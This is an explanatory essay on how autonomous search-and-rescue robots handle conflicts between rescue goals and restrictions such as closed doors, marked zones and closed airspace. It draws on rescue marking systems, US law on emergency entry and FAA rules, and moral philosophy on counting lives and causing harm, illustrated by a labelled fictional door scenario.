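# Conflicts between ethical rules in autonomous search-and-rescue robots, and when a human should decide

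## Rescue robots, their instructions and their supervisors

A search-and-rescue robot is a machine that helps to find, reach or assist people after a disaster or an accident. Some crawl or walk, others fly or float, and they differ widely in how much they do without a human driver. They were first used in the emergency phase of a disaster at the World Trade Center in September 2001, where they kept getting stuck in the rubble or breaking down. By July 2021, the researcher Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University had deployed robots at 29 disasters, according to Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021). Fire services have also adopted them, though this can be slow. Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) describes a process that took New York's fire department 14 years.

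A robot that acts on its own needs instructions, and some of these can conflict. A rescue rule is a broad instruction to help people, above all to save as many lives as possible. A restriction forbids an action, such as opening a closed door, entering a marked zone or flying in prohibited airspace. A robot can usually obey both, but not when it must break a restriction to reach someone who needs help. The robot then either resolves the conflict itself, using whatever its designers built into it, or leaves the decision to a supervisor, a person with the authority to approve, refuse or change what the robot does.

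### What the robots do

Much of a rescue robot's work is searching. After two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026, a Carnegie Mellon University team took snake robots, thin jointed machines with a camera at the front, into collapsed buildings in the city of La Guaira. According to the university's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*, the team worked there from 30 June to 3 July and found no survivors. The searches were still useful, because crews who know that a site is empty can dig elsewhere. In *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations*, Chitikena, Sanfilippo and Ma (2023) suggest that snake robots could also carry tools into hazardous or confined spaces that people and other robots cannot reach.

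Aircraft cover ground faster. Commercial UAV News, in its account of the same disaster, explained that a drone with a thermal camera can scan a large area for body heat. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* credits drones from the company Xtend with helping to save a man trapped under rubble for more than 72 hours. Ground robots and drones can also map a site for the crews who enter after them.

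UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* covers robots that help Ukrainian rescuers fight fires and clear rubble. At the final of a national competition in Guangzhou, China, on 23 October 2026, four-legged robots hauled loads over mud and debris, robot dogs located people through thick smoke, and demolition robots moved along narrow pipes, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). These trials took place on a prepared course, so they are weak evidence of how the robots would perform in a real collapse. Researchers are also developing robots that estimate who is hurt and how badly before a medic arrives. At sea, uncrewed boats can keep watch over wide areas, and they carried out a rescue in June 2026.

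### Who is driving

There are three main ways to control a robot. Under remote control, a person directs the robot's movements from a distance, usually by watching its camera feed, though onboard software may block a move that would cause a collision. Under supervised autonomy, a person sets the task and the robot works out the steps. The supervisor may be in the loop, meaning the robot needs their approval before it acts, or on the loop, meaning they watch and can intervene. Under full autonomy, the robot carries out the whole task without anyone approving its steps or standing ready to stop it.

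These labels describe tasks better than machines, as a rescue near the Strait of Hormuz shows. On Monday 8 June 2026, an uncrewed US Navy boat picked up two Army aviators off the coast of Oman after Iran had apparently shot down their Apache helicopter. AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that an operator piloted the boat remotely. It carried the pair to another location, where a helicopter lifted them out of the sea. The operation took two hours, and military officials called it their first rescue by sea drone. The boat was a 24-foot Corsair. Its maker, Saronic Technologies, sells it as an "autonomous surface vessel" and says it can loiter at sea on its own for more than 50 days, but a person piloted it for this rescue. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told AFP that the Navy uses such drones for surveillance and that they "aren't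 necessarily equipped for search and rescue".

Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its ability to act without outside control. The Corsair has a good deal of self-sufficiency, but on 8 June its pilot directed it. Self-directedness is the part that matters for conflicts between rules, because if a robot never chooses its own next step, its driver has to choose between a rescue rule and a restriction.

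The snake robots in La Guaira worked the same way. Each ran on a tether, and a person steered it much like a video game, according to *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University reports that the driver, Darwin Mick, worked from a remote location while rescue workers and civilians looked at the pictures. These two deployments show that remote control is in use in 2026 on land and at sea, but they are too few to show that it is the norm. Foreign companies also brought drones and qualified pilots to Venezuela, according to Commercial UAV News, but those pilots may have steered the drones by hand or only supervised them as they flew themselves.

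Remote control has drawbacks that push designers away from it. Armed Forces Journal describes a 2007 field study in which the person steering a fully remote-controlled machine in effect became its caretaker and could do nothing else. Radio links also fail inside rubble, leaving a robot that depends on them useless. Each step designers take to free the driver or keep the robot working without a signal moves some decisions from a person to software, possibly including decisions about closed doors.

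### Murphy's law of autonomy

It would be a mistake to expect that move to go as planned. David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people work with complex machines, drew a general lesson from Robin Murphy's case studies of robots in the field and named it after her, with a nod to the proverb that whatever can go wrong will. Murphy's law of autonomy has two halves. Any deployment of robots will "fall short of the target level of autonomy", in the wording that Armed Forces Journal printed. And this shortfall will create or worsen a second one, in the means by which the robots coordinate with the people whose problem they are there to help solve. (The magazine credits the law to Murphy herself, but the formulation is Woods's.)

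Suppose that a team plans for a robot to search a building alone. Because the team expects the robot to need no help, nobody designs a display that shows what it is doing, gives it a way to ask questions, or trains a person to answer them. When the robot meets something its designers did not foresee, a person has to take over without knowing what has happened so far. Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004), in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, trace the problem to developers who underestimate how much coordination their machines will need. They describe automata as brittle, literal-minded and much worse than people at coordinating. A robot mostly does not notice when a person is busy or guess what they need to know, as a human colleague would, so the person has to adjust for both of them.

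More autonomy can make a robot harder to supervise. According to Armed Forces Journal, people gain time for higher-level work as a robot directs itself more, but the robot often has more freedom to act than its competence justifies, and people may trust it too much. Operators of highly autonomous systems often wonder what the machine is doing and why.

Woods's law is a generalization from field experience, much of it from the 2000s, and robots have improved a great deal since. It also gives no figure for how far short a robot will fall. Still, IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, write that autonomous systems "routinely fail to deliver" their expected benefits in the field, and that added autonomy often brings new supervision and coordination work. They base this on earlier research and did not count recent deployments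 themselves, so it supports the law's general direction more than its claim that "any" deployment will fall short.

Even if only a weak version of the law holds, designers who intend a robot to settle every rule conflict by itself should expect it to meet some that it cannot settle. The outcome then depends on the handover, in which the robot passes the decision to the supervisor along with the information needed to make it. Teams that counted on full autonomy are the least likely to have built a good handover.

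### Obligation, prohibition and permission

IJtsma and Hargis distinguish between competency, authority and responsibility, which are easy to confuse when asking what a robot "can" do. Competency is being capable of an action, authority is being permitted to perform it, and responsibility is being accountable for the outcome. A robot with an arm strong enough to open a door has the competency to do so but may lack the authority, and the people who built, deployed or supervised it will probably be accountable for the outcome.

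Philosophers and logicians sort rules using three basic notions. An obligation requires an act, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission leaves the agent free to do it. Each can be defined from the others. For example, a prohibition is an obligation to refrain from an act. An agent has permission in the weak sense when no rule prohibits the act, and in the strong sense when someone with authority has explicitly allowed it. If a robot's rules do not mention windows, it has weak permission to climb in through one, and it gains strong permission when a supervisor tells it to go ahead.

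A restriction such as "Do not open this door" prohibits a specific act, so a robot can find out what it requires by reading a sign. A rescue rule such as "Save as many people as possible" obliges the robot to achieve a result, and it requires opening the door only if that is the best way to achieve it. To decide whether it is, the robot has to estimate who is behind the door, what state they are in, and what will happen to everyone nearby under each option. If the estimate is wrong, the robot will also be wrong about what the rule requires.

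Ethicists have long been divided over whether to judge an act by its results, a view called consequentialism, or by whether it follows the rules that bind the agent, a view called deontology. Suppose that a robot opens a forbidden door, finds no danger and brings out two people. The act was good judged by its results, but it still broke the rules. Many consequentialists, however, judge an act by the results one could reasonably have expected beforehand, so they would fault a reckless act even if nobody got hurt.

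The distinction between rescue rules and restrictions only loosely matches the distinction between ethics based on results and ethics based on duties. Most people who think in terms of duties include a duty to rescue. Someone who cares only about results may still want robots to leave closed doors shut without exception, because they think robots that decide door by door will do more harm over the years. The disagreement is often about how far to trust a robot's estimate, and people who agree completely about the value of a life can still disagree about that.

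### The door case

Arguments of this kind are easier to judge against fixed facts. The door case is fictional, and its numbers do not come from any fire, experiment or fire-service record.

A robot is searching a damaged building with instructions to save as many people as possible. It reaches a closed door marked "do not enter". Two people are probably behind the door, and four more are on the stairs outside. The warning may be out of date, or there may still be a fire behind the door, in which case the closed door is protecting the people on the stairs. The robot can open the door, leave it for human crews, or ask its supervisor and wait.

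| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| People probably behind the door | 2 |
| People on the stairs outside | 4 |
| Chance that the warning still holds because of fire | 0.3 |
| Result of opening if the warning holds | costs 2 lives on average and saves nobody |
| Result of opening at once if the warning does not hold | saves 1.2 more lives than leaving the door to human crews |
| Loss of that gain with delay | 5% of its starting value each minute |
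| Risk on the stairs as time passes | stays the same |
| Time until the supervisor answers | 4 minutes |

The figures for lives are averages over many situations of the same kind, which is why one of them is a fraction. The gain of 1.2 lives includes only what the robot adds, since human crews would eventually reach the door and might save someone themselves. The 5% always refers to the starting value, so the gain shrinks by the same amount every minute. The danger to the people on the stairs stays the same, so waiting four minutes makes opening the door less worthwhile but no safer if there is a fire behind it.

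## What a closed door or a marked zone means

The robot in the door case can read the words "do not enter" correctly and still have very little information about the door. Someone put the sign up because of something they saw or feared, and they may or may not have had the authority to do so. They meant it to apply to certain people and actions, expected it to come down at some point, and probably knew who could allow an exception. A restriction therefore has a reason, an issuer, a scope and an expiry, and often a lawful way to lift it.

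Even a restriction marked only with tape can have someone who set it, a reason, a scope, a way to lift it and an end. The Florida Division of Emergency Management's *Florida Field Operations Guide* (2012) describes the collapse zone that crews set up around a damaged building because debris may fall or the building may collapse further. Rescuers directly involved in finding or freeing victims may go in, while the rest of their team stays outside until they are assigned or rotated in. An assignment lifts the restriction only for the person assigned. For everyone else, it should end when the building is stable.

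A robot that has stored a taped-off zone only as "forbidden" will stop at the tape even when its own team has just assigned it to search inside. It will also stop at tape that a crew forgot to remove. If it detects a trapped person on the far side, it has no basis for deciding whether to cross, because it has no record of what harm crossing might do, whether the tape applies to machines, or whom to ask.

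### Why someone closed the door

The most serious reason is danger to other people, and a closed door in a fire is the clearest example. The Fire Safety Research Institute, an American body that burns furnished houses to study fires, campaigns for people to sleep with their doors shut. According to its round figures, a room with an open door can pass 1,000°F (about 540°C) in a house fire, while a room with a closed door stays near 100°F (about 38°C). Carbon monoxide can reach about 10,000 parts per million in the open room and 1,000 in the closed one, which is still dangerous to breathe for long. How long a door holds depends on its material and on the fire.

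A closed door protects people on either side. Someone in a bedroom may survive a fire in the corridor because the door is shut, and in the door case the four people on the stairs may be safe for the same reason. Opening the door would let heat and smoke out and air in. A fire in a closed space uses up its oxygen and dies down without going out, so it can look weak until air reaches it.

In 2010 Steve Kerber of Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation, published 15 fire experiments in two full-size houses built inside a laboratory. He let each fire run short of air, then opened doors or windows. On average, a firefighter in full protective gear could have survived for only 100 seconds after that in the one-storey house and 200 seconds in the two-storey house. The times would be different in a stairwell, but both averages are shorter than the four minutes the supervisor in the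 door case takes to answer. A robot that opened the door before asking for help could therefore get its answer too late.

Chemicals, gas and radiation also endanger people outside a closed area. In its field guide, the UN-backed International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG, 2021) tells teams to approach a suspected contaminated site from upwind and uphill and to assume the worst until proven otherwise. Teams must also decontaminate their tools and vehicles. A robot that drives through a spill and back to base can carry contamination out on its tracks, even if the spill doesn't harm the robot.

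Other restrictions protect the rescuer. This reason is weakest when the rescuer is a machine, since a crushed robot is a loss of money and equipment. But a robot can still endanger people. The robots at the World Trade Center kept getting stuck, and a stuck robot can block the only passage that a human crew could have used. A heavy robot can bring down a floor onto the people below it, and an ordinary electric motor can ignite leaking gas. A robot therefore has to check that it won't put people at risk before it discounts a warning meant to protect rescuers.

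Privacy and property are a different sort of reason for a restriction, because the person it protects may be the one who needs rescuing. A closed front door normally means that the people inside want to keep strangers out. Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, list privacy among seven ethical concerns in the field. They started with 429 search results and found only six papers that dealt with the ethics of rescue robots in any depth, three of which discuss privacy. One of those three, by Tanzi and colleagues, is about a drone system that finds people by detecting their phones and other connected devices. Such a drone can learn who is at home without opening a door, so a rule about doors doesn't fully protect privacy.

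A robot that enters a bedroom can record video that other people may watch, whereas a firefighter leaves with only a memory of the room. In La Guaira, civilians as well as rescue workers looked at the snake robot's pictures. A rescue may well justify sending in the camera, but who sees the footage afterwards is a separate decision. Property raises similar but smaller problems. Under the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *KSAR Operations Manual* (2023), search crews should mark undamaged garage doors and brickwork with stickers or tape instead of spray paint.

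The last main reason crews close off an area is coordination, because they have already searched it or another team is working there. Going in may be safe, but searching an empty building again takes time away from finding someone trapped under another one. Entering can also disrupt work in progress. FEMA's *National Urban Search and Rescue (US&R) Response System Field Operations Guide* (2003), from the US federal disaster agency, describes how crews place listening devices around a collapsed building, call to anyone trapped inside to knock repeatedly, and keep the area as quiet as they can. A tracked robot driving over the rubble then could drown out the knocking.

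### Marks on buildings

Rescue teams write much of this information on the buildings. The two most relevant marking systems are the international one, which INSARAG maintains, and the American one, which FEMA developed. This account follows the 2020 edition of the INSARAG guidelines, which INSARAG lists as current until the new guidelines it launched in July 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027 (INSARAG, 2026).

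INSARAG's operations manual (2020) presents the marks as a way to share information and avoid duplicated work. They are the default where a country doesn't have its own system, and the local emergency authority decides which system teams use. At the entrance to a site worth searching, a team paints a box containing the site's code, the team's name, the date and how thorough a search it has completed. The team writes any hazards, such as asbestos, above the box. Later teams add their own entries, and when no work remains, someone draws a horizontal line through the whole mark. Teams can also put up cordons to restrict access and warn of dangers.

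American teams use two orange paint marks, each two feet across. A box beside the entrance describes the structure's condition, and a cross without a box records the search.

| Mark | System | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Box with site code, team, date and level of search | INSARAG | A site worth searching; a horizontal line through it means no work remains |
| V with "L-2" or "D-3" under it | INSARAG | Two living or three dead people confirmed at this spot; crews cross out the figures as they remove people |
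| Diamond containing C or D | INSARAG | Fully searched: clear (C), or only the dead remain (D) |
| Empty box | US | Safe enough for search and rescue, with minor damage |
| Box with one diagonal line | US | Significant damage; some areas may need propping up |
| Box with a cross in it | US | Not safe for search and rescue; may suddenly collapse further |
| One diagonal line without a box | US | A team is searching inside |
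| Cross without a box | US | The team has left; notes around the cross give its name, the time, hazards and victims |

A robot could easily confuse two of the American marks. An orange cross inside a box means that the building may collapse, while the cross alone means that a team has finished searching it. If the box has faded and the robot detects only the cross, it would mistake a warning of collapse for a sign that the search is finished.

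The cross in a box is the closest American mark to "do not enter", but it isn't an absolute ban. FEMA's guide says that under this mark "remote search operations may proceed at significant risk", and it calls for safe places to shelter and quick ways out if people go in to carry out a rescue. The Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Urban Search and Rescue Markings and Signals* labels the three boxes as low, moderate and high risk. Some systems are blunter. The ACT Ambulance Service's *Structural Marking System*, from the Australian Capital Territory, has crews write G for "go" or NG for "no go", though the mark also has room for the hazard and the times when the team went in and came out.

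To a trained crew, a warning mark is a dated finding by a named team about a specific danger. The sign in the door case has no date, name or hazard on it. The fire service, the building's manager or a frightened tenant may have posted it, and a robot that gives it the same weight as an official mark is guessing who did.

Dates matter because the marks become outdated. Under FEMA's guide, each new assessment is added below the last with its time, date and author, and if the old information is no longer correct, the assessor paints a new box. Teams mark rooms, hallways and stairwells separately, since one part of a building can be sound while another is about to fall. An old mark can understate or overstate the danger. An aftershock can ruin a building marked with an empty box, and a gas warning can remain after a crew has shut off the gas. "Searched and clear" tends to stay accurate longer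 than "safe", because it is wrong only if someone has gone back in or the first search missed someone.

When an American team stops a search before finishing, it paints a filled circle at the centre of the single diagonal line that marks a search in progress, according to the *Unit Log Book* from TEEX, a Texas training agency. The team also notes when it stopped, which areas it covered and who is still inside. Without the circle, other teams might think the searchers were still there and not finish the search.

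Kansas crews log where they have searched on SARCOP, a shared digital map that people from the field to the emergency operations centre can see. INSARAG writes that its own online system has reduced the need to paint search marks on buildings, but it keeps the paint because anyone at the site can read it. A connected robot could compare the map with the paint and, where they disagree, check which is newer. Inside rubble, where radio links fail, the robot may have only the paint.

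### When rescuers may cross

When a mark warns of danger, the operation's commander normally decides whether to proceed, with advice from specialists in structures or hazardous materials. INSARAG's field guide lists the factors in a "go or no-go" decision: how long the job will take, what the protective equipment can withstand, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, what resources the team has, and how secure the site is. It also distinguishes rescuing people who may be alive from recovering the dead, which can justify much less risk. If a crew easily isolates or removes the hazard, the site counts as safe and work continues. The Kansas manual lists burning buildings and serious chemical spills among its "no go" conditions, and allows forced entry during its most thorough searches only when the incident's commanders direct it.

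A commander could make such a decision for a robot in advance by assigning it to a zone and setting conditions, such as a gas reading at which it must turn back. The robot could then cross the tape without asking again, because a person had already made the decision. If the robot reached an unexpected warning and went ahead, it would be making the decision itself. Designers would still have to work out how to write such conditions into software.

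The oldest exception, which lawyers call necessity, allows a person to break a lesser rule to prevent a greater harm, without needing a commander. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a private citizen may enter someone else's land or house if it "is or reasonably appears to be necessary to prevent serious harm". He cites several cases, including *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), in which Vermont's highest court sided with a family who had tied their boat to a stranger's dock during a storm. Courts judge whether the person's decision was reasonable at the time, even if the danger later turns out not to have been real.

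Under the privilege of necessity, rescuers may do only what a reasonable person would think the emergency requires, and they may not enter for someone's benefit if they know, or have reason to know, that this person doesn't want them to. The privilege also overrides only the owner's objection, so breaking down a stranger's door can be lawful and still be dangerous, for example because there is a fire behind it.

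Necessity is a poor model for an autonomous robot, even though it lets the person at the door decide alone and on the spot. The privilege belongs to someone who judged that entry was needed, and a robot has no legal privileges of its own. The people who sent it would have to rely on theirs, which would be awkward if none of them had made that judgment.

Public rescuers in the United States, including fire services, must also follow the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches and usually requires a judge's warrant to enter a home. *Case v. Montana*, decided on 14 January 2026, concerned the emergency exception to the warrant requirement. William Case had threatened suicide on the phone to his former girlfriend, who then heard a pop followed by silence. Police officers knocked, shouted through a window and saw an empty holster and what looked like a note. About 40 minutes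 after arriving, they went in without a warrant. Case, who was hiding in a closet, threw open its curtain while holding something that looked like a gun, and an officer shot and wounded him.

The Court unanimously upheld the entry. Officers may enter if they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. They don't need probable cause, the standard for criminal investigations. But the Court faulted Montana's highest court for using a test that resembled reasonable suspicion, the weaker standard for stopping a person in the street. Once inside, officers may search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require. The Court also left in place a 2021 decision against a broader power to enter homes as "community caretaking". In that case, police had entered a man's home to remove his guns after he had left for the hospital.

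Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that entering can itself create the danger, a concern that applies well beyond the police. Case had confronted police once before, apparently trying to get them to shoot him, and Sotomayor suggested that in some such situations officers should first talk from a distance, telephone, or bring in relatives or mental-health professionals. A small robot with a loudspeaker might help officers talk and look without walking in armed, but it might also terrify the person inside.

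The ruling is about officers who went in themselves. The same reasoning probably applies if an officer weighs the evidence and sends in a robot, because a person has still made the decision. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a robot that enters on its own. The test is objective, so heat readings or a recorded cry for help could supply the facts, but the Court asks what an officer had reason to believe. On a cautious reading, a person should review those facts before the robot enters a home. In a large disaster, a commander might review them for a whole row of collapsed houses at once. That would be harder to defend for a street of lightly damaged houses, where little suggests that anyone inside is hurt.

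Closed airspace is different because the person who closed it can often be reached during the emergency. After a disaster, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may close the airspace over an area so that helicopters can fly low without meeting drones. Its rules for small drones include an emergency exception, 14 CFR 107.21. In "an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action", the remote pilot in command may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires, and must report the departure in writing if the FAA asks. This clearly covers a pilot who breaks the height limit to avoid hitting a helicopter. It's a stretch to apply it when a person is trapped on the ground inside closed airspace, because that emergency is not in flight.

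The FAA can quickly approve emergency drone flights that its ordinary rules don't allow, through its special governmental interest process. Fire services, search-and-rescue teams and others responding to an emergency send a request to an FAA operations centre. The applicant must already have a remote pilot certificate or an FAA authorisation to fly, and an approval adds permission for the particular operation, with conditions. If the FAA refuses, the applicant must follow the ordinary rules. The FAA therefore decides whether the drone may enter a zone, and the pilot decides how to fly it there. A drone that steers itself could fly under such an approval with a pilot responsible for it, but it couldn't grant itself the approval. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for largely automated flights beyond a pilot's sight, known as Part 108, would also keep named people responsible for overseeing operations.

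### The same door with four reasons

Suppose first that the sign in the door case is there because of fire. All the numbers in the table then apply, and the restriction protects the four people on the stairs. A robot can check for fire without touching the handle, by measuring the door's temperature and looking for smoke around its edges. A hot door would raise the probability of fire from 0.3 towards 1, while a cool door would lower it, though not to zero, since a fire may be burning further inside or may have run short of air. The incident commander is the right person to lift the restriction, and may know things the robot doesn't, for example that a crew put the fire out an hour ago.

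Now suppose that an engineer put up the sign because the floor behind the door may give way. Opening the door would no longer endanger the four people on the stairs, so the loss of two lives in the table doesn't apply. The danger is to whoever steps inside, and the engineer was probably thinking of firefighters. A light robot may be well suited to going in, much as FEMA's guide allows remote searches in unsafe buildings. It would still have to estimate whether its weight could bring the floor down with two people on it. The commander could settle the matter quickly by asking the engineer whether the warning was meant for robots.

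If a tenant put up the sign to keep strangers out, the restriction protects the two people who may need help. In the United States, a public rescue team can't enter just because the two are probably inside. It also needs a reasonable basis for believing that they are hurt or in immediate danger, which the damage to the building may provide. The robot should call out first, as the officers did in Montana. Silence would strengthen the case for going in, but a clear "we're fine, stay out" would weaken it a great deal. A supervisor who hears the reply can decide whether the robot goes in. If it does, it should look for people and not search their belongings.

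Finally, another rescue team may have left the sign. If that team meant "already searched", the sign conflicts with the robot's estimate that two people are inside. The sign may be out of date, the team or the robot may be mistaken, or the team may have found the two people and gone to fetch cutting tools. In the last case, the robot would gain little by opening the door, because human crews are already on their way back. The shared map or a radio call could show which explanation is right. If the other team has moved on without searching the room, its reason for keeping others out no longer applies.

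The current sign includes none of this information. If the robot can't find out more, it could apply INSARAG's rule for suspected contamination and assume the worst, which here is fire. That would protect the people on the stairs, but the robot would leave two people behind the door whenever the real reason was less serious.

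## Saving the most lives as a rule for robots

A robot could estimate the outcome of each option and choose the one that saves the most lives, instead of assuming the worst about an unexplained sign. Whoever programs it would still have to decide what to count.

### What to count

A robot doesn't know in advance who will survive, so it can maximise only the expected number of survivors. This is an average, like those in the door case, and the robot finds it by adding up each person's chance of survival. If an action gives three people chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected number is 1.6, and the rule ranks that action above any with a smaller total.

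The expected number of lives saved does not show how the risk is spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. When a second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A robot that maximises expected lives would rate the two options equally under either description. That consistency is an advantage, but a commander may still prefer to save 200 for certain and would have to write that preference into the rule.

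Counting lives, as in the door case, treats a child and a 90-year-old alike, while counting life-years, the time each person would go on to live, favours the child. Suppose a robot can reach only one of two people, and both will die without help. With its help, a 20-year-old has a 0.4 chance of surviving and 60 years ahead, and a 70-year-old has a 0.8 chance and 15 years ahead. Counting lives favours the older person, by 0.8 expected lives to 0.4, but counting life-years favours the younger, by 24 expected years to 12. One line of thought in *Save the Five*, a philosophical paper about rescue, is that a rescuer has no duty to pick the healthier of two people just because they would live longer. Counting lives also has a practical advantage, because through smoke and dust a robot has a better chance of telling whether someone is breathing than of guessing how many years they have left.

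In its plain form, the rule also treats one death the robot causes as cancelling out one life it saves. Many philosophers object to that, and a few object to comparing numbers of people at all.

### Do the numbers count?

The usual case for saving the larger group has four steps:

1. Each person's death is bad, and no stranger's death is worse than another's.
2. Five deaths are therefore worse than one.
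3. A rescuer who has no special tie to anyone, and who would violate nobody's rights either way, should prevent the worse outcome.
4. So the rescuer should save the five.

The philosopher John Taurek rejected the second step in his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?* In his example, six people need a drug to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. According to Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), Taurek thought you may give the drug to the five but don't have to. In his view, each outcome is better for whoever it saves, but neither is simply better. He suggested flipping a coin, which gives all six people an even chance, and he would have done the same with fifty people against one.

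Taurek also argued from friendship. Most people think you may save a friend instead of five strangers, and Taurek found it hard to see how there could be a general duty to save the larger number if friendship can override it. This argument is weak when the rescuer is a robot, because a robot has no friends and a public fire service wouldn't want it to favor particular people.

Taurek conceded that people who jointly pay for a rescue ship could all agree in advance that its captain should save the most people. None of them knows whether they will one day be among the many or the few, so this policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. A robot's rule is a policy of this kind, because someone writes it before the disaster, when nobody knows who will need rescue, and the public often pays for the machine.

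*Save the Five* turns the same idea into a stricter argument. Six people are about to be stranded, five on a big island and one on a small one. A die roll has already settled who goes where, but nobody has seen the result, and the rescue ship must leave now. For any one of the six, one plan gives a 1/6 chance of survival and another gives 5/6, with no effect on anyone else, so surely you should choose the second. Making this choice for all six people gives 64 possible combinations. In 63 of them, at least one person has the worse chance and could have had the better one at nobody's expense. In the remaining combination, everyone has a 5/6 chance, and the ship goes to the big island.

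A follower of Taurek can reply that this argument works only while nobody knows who is where, and that a coin flip is still fair once we know who is alone on the small island. *Save the Five* argues that this reply fails for rescues of strangers, including Taurek's own example. The reply matters less for robots because their designers have to choose the rule beforehand.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group, as if a fair die decided it. Someone who lives alone on a farm knows in advance that they will nearly always be in the smaller group, so a policy of sending robots to crowded buildings first lowers their chance of rescue in every flood. They could reasonably reject a policy that people in a tower block accept. A fire service might respond by keeping one robot for outlying houses, even if this saves slightly fewer people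 on average.

Some proposals fall between always saving the larger group and flipping a coin. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers matter but that we need not always save the larger group. Another proposal is a lottery that draws one person's name at random and saves that person's group. With five people against one, the five have a 5/6 chance and the one has 1/6. Always saving the five saves 5 lives, while the lottery saves about 4.3 on average and the coin saves 3. When the people at risk are strangers who faced similar odds beforehand, it is hard to justify saving fewer of them on average.

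### Causing a death

In Taurek's drug example, anyone who goes without the drug dies of an illness the rescuer didn't cause, but opening a door can kill people who would have been safe. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, argue that robots in healthcare, including those that help first responders, need a principle of doing no harm. This principle puts avoiding harm the robot would directly cause ahead of total benefit, so a robot may not kill one person to save five. They reason that people mustn't use machines to escape their own duties, so a medic may not send a robot that will do something the medic may not do.

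The philosopher James Rachels thought that causing a death is no worse than letting one happen. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that how much we blame someone is separate from how much it takes to justify an act. He thought it takes more to override your right not to be killed than your right to be helped, because otherwise other people could use your body whenever they needed it more than you did.

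One way to express this is to count a death you cause w times as much as a death you fail to prevent. Some well-known cases suggest how large w might be. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it. If they are right, w is at most 5. (Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander, later decided that turning it was wrong.) In Frances Kamm's version, there are five people on each track. It seems clear that the bystander must then leave the trolley alone, so w is greater than 1. But in another of Kamm's cases, a driver can get five people to hospital in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. That seems wrong, which would require a w above 5. No single value fits all these judgments, so w can only be a rough setting for one kind of situation.

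Philosophers dispute whether opening a door on a fire causes harm or merely allows it, because the fire does the killing and the robot only removes what was holding it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of such cases. Some philosophers class them all as causing harm, and others as allowing it. A third group puts them in a separate category, and some in that group think removing a barrier is harder to justify than standing by but easier to justify than killing. Jeff McMahan decides case by case. He thinks removing a barrier merely allows harm if you provided the barrier yourself and it either needs your continued effort or hasn't yet started to work. The closed door fails this test because the robot didn't provide it, it stays shut by itself, and it is already holding back the fire.

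Philippa Foot counted keeping a harmful process going, when it would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm and not just allowing it. A robot does harm in this sense if it opens a door and lets air reach a fire that would otherwise have died out.

Some reasons for distinguishing killing from letting die apply less well to robots. Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, partly because saving them would mean interfering with the person who would have to help, but making a robot help doesn't wrong the robot. The people on the stairs still have the same claim not to be burned, whoever or whatever opens the door. This suggests that w should be lower for a robot than for a person, but still above 1.

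Whether a robot has caused harm also depends on its task. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient. The robot has caused the infection that follows, even though it technically only failed to act. Similarly, a rescue robot that props a fire door open and drives off is responsible for the smoke that reaches the stairs.

### Opening the door

In the door case, opening at once gains 1.2 lives if the warning is out of date and costs 2 if it still holds, so the expected result is:

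0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.84 − 0.60 = +0.24 lives

Leaving the door shut scores 0, so a robot that maximises expected lives opens it. If deaths that the robot causes count w times as much, opening the door scores 0.84 − 0.60w, which reaches zero when w is 1.4. Anyone who thinks that causing a death is at least 1.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one should therefore want the door left shut. An absolute ban on causing harm works like an infinite w and keeps the door shut if there is any chance of fire.

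The answer also depends heavily on the 0.3. If p is the chance that the warning holds, opening is worth 1.2 − 3.2p lives.

| Chance that the warning holds | Expected lives gained by opening | Opening is favoured if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.88 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | +0.56 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.24 | 1.4 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.6 |

Even with w at 1, an error of eight percentage points is enough to reverse the decision. If 0.3 is right, a robot that opens 100 such doors saves 24 more lives than one that leaves them all shut. If the true figure is 0.4, the robot that opens them saves 8 fewer.

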